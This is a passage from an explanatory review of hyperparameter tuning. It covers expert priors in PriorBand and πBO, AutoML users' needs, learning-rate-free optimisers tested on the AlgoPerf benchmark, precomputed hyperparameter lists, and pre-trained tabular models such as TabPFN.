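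With 256 configurations, eight rounds and a 5 per cent chance of error, the logarithm is 10.6. Suppose the leader is ahead of its rival by 0.1, exactly as the expert expected. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.05, the discount is 2 and the search needs 19 per cent less training. If $\sigma_0$ is 0.025, the discount is 8 and the search needs 75 per cent less. If the expert ranked the two configurations the wrong way round, the discount becomes a penalty, but the program never trains for longer than ordinary successive halving would.

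In the experiments, the most informative prior ranked the configurations by quality. On artificial training curves, it cut the budget from 1,150 evaluations to 256, or about 80 per cent. That left an average of one evaluation per configuration, so the choice relied mostly on the prior. On a standard collection of neural network results, the same prior cut the budget by about 35 per cent with almost no loss of quality. A prior that treated all configurations alike saved very little, and one with the ranking reversed did no noticeable harm.

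The reversed ranking is a fairly easy test, though, because it contradicts the results and so delays the stop. A prior that favours an early leader would bring the stop forward, even if that leader would have fallen behind with more training. The guarantee against this requires the predictions of final scores to be accurate already, and Hennig and colleagues say they may not be when the kernel doesn't suit the training curves. The discount also grows with the expert's confidence. Halving $\sigma_0$ quadruples it, whether or not the extra confidence is justified.

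### What people want to control

Lindauer and colleagues argue for bringing people back into AutoML because they think that experts and search programs are good at different things, and that systems designed to run without people have less potential than systems designed to work with them. They also distinguish users with different needs. Specialists in a field such as biology mostly want to communicate their goals and knowledge, and to understand the final model. Data scientists want to stay in charge but hand over the repetitive work. Machine learning researchers nearly always need full control.

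Lindauer and colleagues cite a study in which people with more technical expertise preferred less automation. In another, people who found an AutoML system too rigid added their knowledge of the field by altering the objective. This hides their opinion, because a reader would take the altered objective for a statement of what the user wanted from the model. Stating that knowledge as a prior would keep the goal separate from the guess about how to reach it. Lindauer and colleagues accept that involving people takes up scarce expert time, and that some knowledge is too complicated to express as simple constraints. πBO and PriorBand accept any distribution as a prior, but the experiments mostly used a separate bell curve for each hyperparameter, which can't express a belief like "a high learning rate works only with strong regularisation".

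In *ATMSeer*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019) asked six people what they wanted to control. Three were machine learning experts, and the others built models in biology, urban planning and finance. They cared most about three decisions: which algorithms and settings to search, how long to run the search, and which of the resulting models to use. One wanted to try a particular algorithm first because it usually worked on their protein data. Another preferred models that didn't change much when the hyperparameters did, so the top-scoring model might not be the right choice.

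Wang and colleagues also observed that people who can't see what an AutoML system has tried tend to distrust its answer and give the system as much computing time as they can. Their program displays the models during the search and lets the user pause it, change the search space and resume. The sample was small, with six people recruited through personal contacts, but the first two decisions are among those a person must make before any search begins. Letting people revise them during the search makes it more important to record the changes.

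Stated priors won't win over everyone who tunes by hand. Hvarfner and colleagues suggest that people prefer hand-tuning partly because Bayesian optimisation can't use what they know. But better performance is only one of the six goals that Hasebrook and colleagues identified from their interviews. Their list of 14 circumstances that affect the choice of method includes the available computing power and whether the user can trace what the method did. A prior saves trials, which helps with performance and with limited computing power. It doesn't teach a beginner how the model behaves, and it adds a choice that reviewers used to grid search may question.

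### Seeing what a search did

Traceability is easier to provide. The DeepCAVE dashboard by Segel and colleagues reads the records of several common tuning programs, including SMAC and Optuna, during or after a search. One display maps the configurations tried, which can show that the search stayed in one part of the search space. Another estimates how much each hyperparameter contributed to the differences in score. A third compares scores after short and long training, so a Hyperband user can check whether the early results predicted the later ones well.

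The dashboard can also show several searches side by side, such as ones with different optimisers or search spaces. The same comparison would work for a search with an expert's prior and one without. Researchers can export the plots for their papers. Segel and colleagues report using the tool on searches with up to 39 hyperparameters.

PriorBand's sampling records can show whether an expert's beliefs were good. Mallik and colleagues plotted the share of samples from each source on an artificial function. PriorBand kept sampling from a good prior about as often as from around the best configuration found so far, but it had almost stopped sampling from a bad prior after one full round of Hyperband. An expert could use such a plot to revise their beliefs before the next project, and a reader could use it to judge how much the result depended on those beliefs.

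### Can a prior favour the researcher's own method?

A researcher who compares a new method with an old one knows the new one better and can write a better prior for it. The comparison would still look fair, because both methods would have the same program, search space and number of trials. Results from Mallik and colleagues suggest how large the advantage could be. On a network that classifies CIFAR-100 photographs, Hyperband had an average validation error of 33.8 per cent after five full trainings, and PriorBand with a good prior had 25.8 per cent. If a researcher presented these as results for two different networks, readers would see an eight-point improvement, although the network is the same. After 12 trainings the gap was still about four points.

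Hvarfner and colleagues acknowledge that πBO "induces user bias into the optimization" and that a careless user could reinforce their own beliefs, because a high $\beta$ keeps the search close to where that user already wanted to look.

The main reply is that the prior is a formula, which a researcher can publish and anyone can change. Hvarfner and colleagues released the exact priors for all their experiments along with the code. A sceptic could rerun the comparison with flat priors for both methods, or ask the old method's inventors to supply a prior for it. If the new method wins every time, its advantage doesn't come from the prior. If it wins only with its inventor's prior, it may work well only for people who understand it. Each rerun is a full search, however, so checking large networks this way may take too much computing power.

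A flat prior isn't neutral, because it depends on the range and scale of the search space. Researchers who don't state a prior still choose one when they set that range and scale.

Researchers can also limit their own discretion by applying the same rule to every method. In their network-tuning experiments, Hvarfner and colleagues centred each numerical hyperparameter's bell curve on a published default, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. Anyone could apply this rule to a rival method without knowing much about it. However, the rule would favour methods with well-tuned defaults, and a new method's only defaults are those its inventor chose.

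Publishing the prior doesn't show how the researcher arrived at it. Someone who tries 25 configurations by hand and then centers a bell-curve prior on the best one has used those 25 trials to guide the search. If the paper reports only the 12 training runs that followed, it leaves out about two thirds of the tuning. A complete report would give the source of each prior and the number of trials behind it, including any trials on the competing methods. Researchers can seldom give that number for beliefs they have built up over years of similar work. For those, readers would have to rely on rerunning the search with a different prior.

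## Could there be nothing left to tune?

Researchers can try to eliminate hyperparameters instead of searching for better values. Some have built training methods that set the learning rate automatically. Others look for one setting that works for almost any task, or pre-train a network so that it can make predictions from a new table of data without further training.

### A learning rate that sets itself

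For simple bowl-shaped problems, theory gives the best fixed learning rate for a run of $K$ steps:

$$\eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{K}}$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and $G$ is the largest size the gradient can have. Nobody knows $D$ before training. Ivgi, Hinder and Carmon (2023), in *DoG is SGD's Best Friend*, replace the unknowns with quantities that a program can measure as it goes:

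$$\eta_t = \frac{\max_{i \le t} \lVert x_i - x_0 \rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \le t} \lVert g_i \rVert^2}}$$

The numerator is the furthest the parameters $x$ have been from their starting point, and stands in for $D$. The denominator combines the sizes of all the gradients $g$ so far, and stands in for $G\sqrt{K}$. DoG is short for "distance over gradients".

At the start the parameters haven't moved, so the formula gives zero, and the user has to pick a small length for the first step. The exact length usually matters little. Suppose there is one parameter, its best value is 100 units away, and the gradient has size 1 all the way there. If the first step is 0.01, later steps lengthen as the distance from the start grows, and DoG gets there in about 42 steps. Fixed steps of 0.01 would take 10,000. Making the first step a hundred times smaller raises DoG's total only to about 80.

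Ivgi and colleagues tested DoG on 23 language and image tasks, mostly by fine-tuning networks that had already been trained. SGD with a carefully tuned learning rate rarely cut DoG's error by more than a twentieth, for example from 5 per cent to 4.75. Well-tuned Adam usually beat both. DoG also contains a constant that users don't see. Its formula could be multiplied by any number, and the inventors chose 1 because their theory suggested it and their experiments supported it.

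### Eight tasks, one setting

*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* defines a hyperparameter-free training algorithm as one that works well across many workloads without the user making any choice for a particular workload. A workload is a model, a dataset, a loss and a measure of success. A hyperparameter-free algorithm can therefore have a dozen settings, as long as the same values work everywhere. For example, people could tune it once on handwritten digits and reuse the settings for machine translation.

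The researchers used the eight workloads of AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms. The workloads are predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images (with two networks), recognising speech (also with two), predicting the properties of molecules, and translating text. On each workload, the algorithm must reach a target validation score within a time limit.

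In an initial test, ten learning-rate-free methods and variants ran with the settings in their inventors' published code and no weight decay. Only one reached any target, and it reached just one target. On a speech task, DoG had a word error rate of 47 per cent, against 8 per cent for NadamW, a variant of Adam.

That comparison favours NadamW, because the researchers had already searched for a NadamW setting that suits these workloads. They therefore ran the same kind of search for five of the learning-rate-free methods. They drew 200 random configurations of the remaining hyperparameters, such as momentum and regularisation, and trained each one on all eight workloads. DoG reached no target with any of them. Only Prodigy and Mechanic reached more than two targets, so they went on to the final stage. There, the researchers retrained the best three configurations with five random seeds and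 kept the best one.

An AlgoPerf score measures how often an algorithm reaches the targets and how close its time is to that of the fastest algorithm in the comparison. An algorithm that is fastest on every workload scores 1. The last column shows the scores after the researchers added Schedule-Free Adam to the comparison.

| Algorithm, one setting for all workloads | Targets reached, out of 8 | Score | Score with the extra competitor |
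|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4 | 0.498 | 0.478 |
| NadamW | 5 | 0.480 | 0.442 |
| Prodigy (learning-rate-free) | 5 | 0.477 | 0.443 |
| Mechanic (learning-rate-free) | 4 | 0.469 | 0.409 |
| Schedule-Free Adam | 7 | | 0.860 |

The researchers conclude that the best learning-rate-free methods lag slightly behind NadamW. The lag is too small to mean much, since adding a competitor put Prodigy level with NadamW. But NadamW's search had to cover an extra hyperparameter with the same 200 configurations and still did as well, so removing the learning rate didn't make the other settings noticeably easier to find. The researchers also used the same eight workloads to choose the settings and to judge them, so all the scores are probably better than they would be on a new task.

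Somebody also had to choose how long to train. Most of these methods need a schedule that shrinks the learning rate to zero by the end of the run, so the length of the run must be set in advance. The researchers set it at a third, a half or two thirds of the maximum that AlgoPerf's time limit allows, which ranges from about 32,000 steps for adverts to 560,000 for images. Someone with a new problem has no such maximum to start from.

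Schedule-Free Adam avoids this choice. It keeps a running average of the parameters, computes gradients at a point between the average and the current parameters, and uses the average as the finished model, so the user can stop training at any time. Its score in the table is approximate because the results come from a competition on different hardware, but its lead is very large.

### Later AlgoPerf results

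Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report on that competition in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. One track required entrants to use a single setting for every workload or to count any tuning as training time. A version of the schedule-free method was the only entry in that track to beat the organisers' baseline, training about 8 per cent faster on average. On the seven workloads that both trained successfully, it was also about 10 per cent faster than a baseline that got five parallel tuning trials per workload. But it would have come only eighth against entrants who got five trials.

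*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round. The organisers added a language model, bringing the number of workloads to nine, and compared 13 entries. An improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first, but it reached only six of the nine targets, and no entry reached the target for ResNet-50. When the same algorithm was written in a different software library, it reached five targets, and the set was different.

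The runner-up, AdEMAMix, is meant to improve on AdamW by gradually phasing in a long memory of past gradients. The entrant fixed the phase-in at 500,000 steps, but the workloads last between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the memory was never really active. The entry came second because it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the memory came twelfth. When the organisers made every target 10 per cent easier, that version rose to second and the original runner-up fell to seventh.

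They also measured how much speed people lose by using one setting for every workload. They ran the same 100 configurations of each algorithm on all nine workloads and scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time it took to reach the target. A score of 1 means that the run reached the target exactly at the time limit, and higher scores mean faster training.

| Algorithm | Best configuration for each workload | Best single configuration | Share kept |
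|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NadamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is the best algorithm when tuned for each workload, while NadamW is narrowly the best when one setting has to work for all of them. Such a setting is hard to find because the workloads need very different learning rates. With NadamW, the best rates for the two speech networks hardly overlap, even though both train on the same recordings.

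DiLoCo looks the easiest to tune, probably in part because the organisers searched its main learning rate over a narrower range than NadamW's. Only 1 per cent of DiLoCo's configurations did very badly, compared with 70 per cent for NadamW. The highest learning rate in DiLoCo's range was about three times the lowest, while in NadamW's it was 500 times the lowest.

### A short public list

If one setting can't cover every task, a few might. In *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) ran 200 NadamW configurations on each of the original eight workloads, 1,600 runs in all. They then built a list of five configurations, adding at each step the one that most improved the combined result. Auto-sklearn's portfolio works in a similar way.

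To test the method fairly, for each of the eight workloads they built a list from the other seven and tried it on the one left out. The lists reached the target on seven of the eight. Five evenly spaced learning rates reached it on only two, as did five trials of Vizier, and ten Vizier trials reached it on three. A list from 2020, derived from much smaller problems, reached it on none.

The lists failed on one workload, translation. Medapati and colleagues suggest that a library with another text model would have helped, since the other seven workloads gave the procedure little evidence about what text models need. Their final list, built from all eight, is public, but users still have to decide how long to train.

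### From small models to large ones

A setting that works on a small model often fails on a larger version of the same model. The Adam optimizer changes every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If we widen a layer from 256 inputs to 4,096 and all the changes push its output in the same direction, the output moves 16 times as far. One remedy is to divide the learning rate of such layers by their width. Rules of this kind, such as the μ-parameterization that Yang and colleagues published in 2022, let people tune a small copy of a model and use the settings on the large one.

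The transfer relies on the data and the basic design staying the same, so it doesn't help with choosing settings for a different task. Somebody also has to tune the small model. But a company that can afford to train the large model only once can run a proper search on a small copy, when it would otherwise often have to guess. Medapati and colleagues suggest their list as a starting point for such searches, though they haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

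### Predicting from a table without tuning

Prior Labs' TabPFN learns from artificial tables, much as the pre-trained surrogates of Müller and colleagues learn from artificial tuning problems. Like those surrogates, it makes its predictions in one pass, in this case the answers for new rows.

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its model beat a wide range of existing methods on TabArena's smaller tables in a single pass. The version for predicting numbers still gained a lot from tuning, and overtook AutoGluon 1.4 only after a search over 60 configurations. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports that its model ranked first on TabArena, leading AutoGluon 1.6 by 130 Elo points, which means it won about two comparisons in three, in a fifth of the time. A month later, the Kumo Tabular team reported first place for its own network.

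Most of the human choices are in the design of the artificial tables used for pre-training. *Beyond IID* (June 2026) introduced the BeyondArena benchmark and found that pre-trained networks did well on small tables with a random split into training and test rows. Trees and conventional neural networks still did better on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and on grouped data, where the model has to make predictions for a group, such as a hospital, that is missing from the training rows. Three months later Prior Labs, one of the institutions behind BeyondArena, released TabPFN-3.5 with artificial tables "tuned towards high-cardinality, wide, and grouped data". High-cardinality columns have very many categories, as postcodes do.

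The new model ranked first on BeyondArena overall, though tuned neural networks kept their lead on grouped data, very large tables, and predictions about later dates. Prior Labs also gave its models the group labels on some datasets, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure. Users still have a small choice to make among the standard model, a faster one, and a slower, more accurate one.

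### Is a default just somebody else's decision?

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes judging progress by how few hyperparameters people must set. Kriuk doubts that large pre-trained models have made much progress by this standard, because their users still choose prompts and fine-tuning settings: "The human has been moved, not removed." The same objection applies to every method here. Ivgi's team chose the 1 in DoG's formula, an entrant chose AdEMAMix's 500,000 steps, and Prior Labs chose the artificial tables. Counting only the settings that users see leaves out all of these choices.

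The objection is correct, but it matters who decides and what they know at the time. Like the designers of Vizier, Medapati and colleagues made their choice without knowing who would use it. They also did the 1,600 runs only once, and everyone who uses the list gets the same five settings.

Other people can also check a public choice. After the first AlgoPerf competition, the organisers recalculated the scores with each workload left out in turn, and the winners stayed the same in all but one case. They now want anyone who publishes a training algorithm to include default settings or a search space, with advice on tuning it for a given budget. Inventors often publish only an update rule and leave the settings to the user.

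However, a poor default affects everyone who accepts it, as BoTorch's old length scales did. Even a good default gives worse results than tuning would. In the AlgoPerf comparison, NadamW kept only 66 per cent of its tuned score when run with a default, and Muon kept less than half.

A default also suits the tasks on which somebody chose it. BeyondArena's curators kept 142 of 1,128 datasets, partly by judgement, and at least two of them reviewed about half of those they kept. They also had to decide what each dataset was for. The same bank records could be used to find fraud among past transactions, where a random split is fair, or to stop fraud as it happens, where the test rows must come later than the training rows. The best model on one split may not be the best on the other.

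People whose data resemble the benchmark's can reasonably accept the default. Others have to compare it with a tuned alternative to find out whether it suits them, which takes at least a short search.
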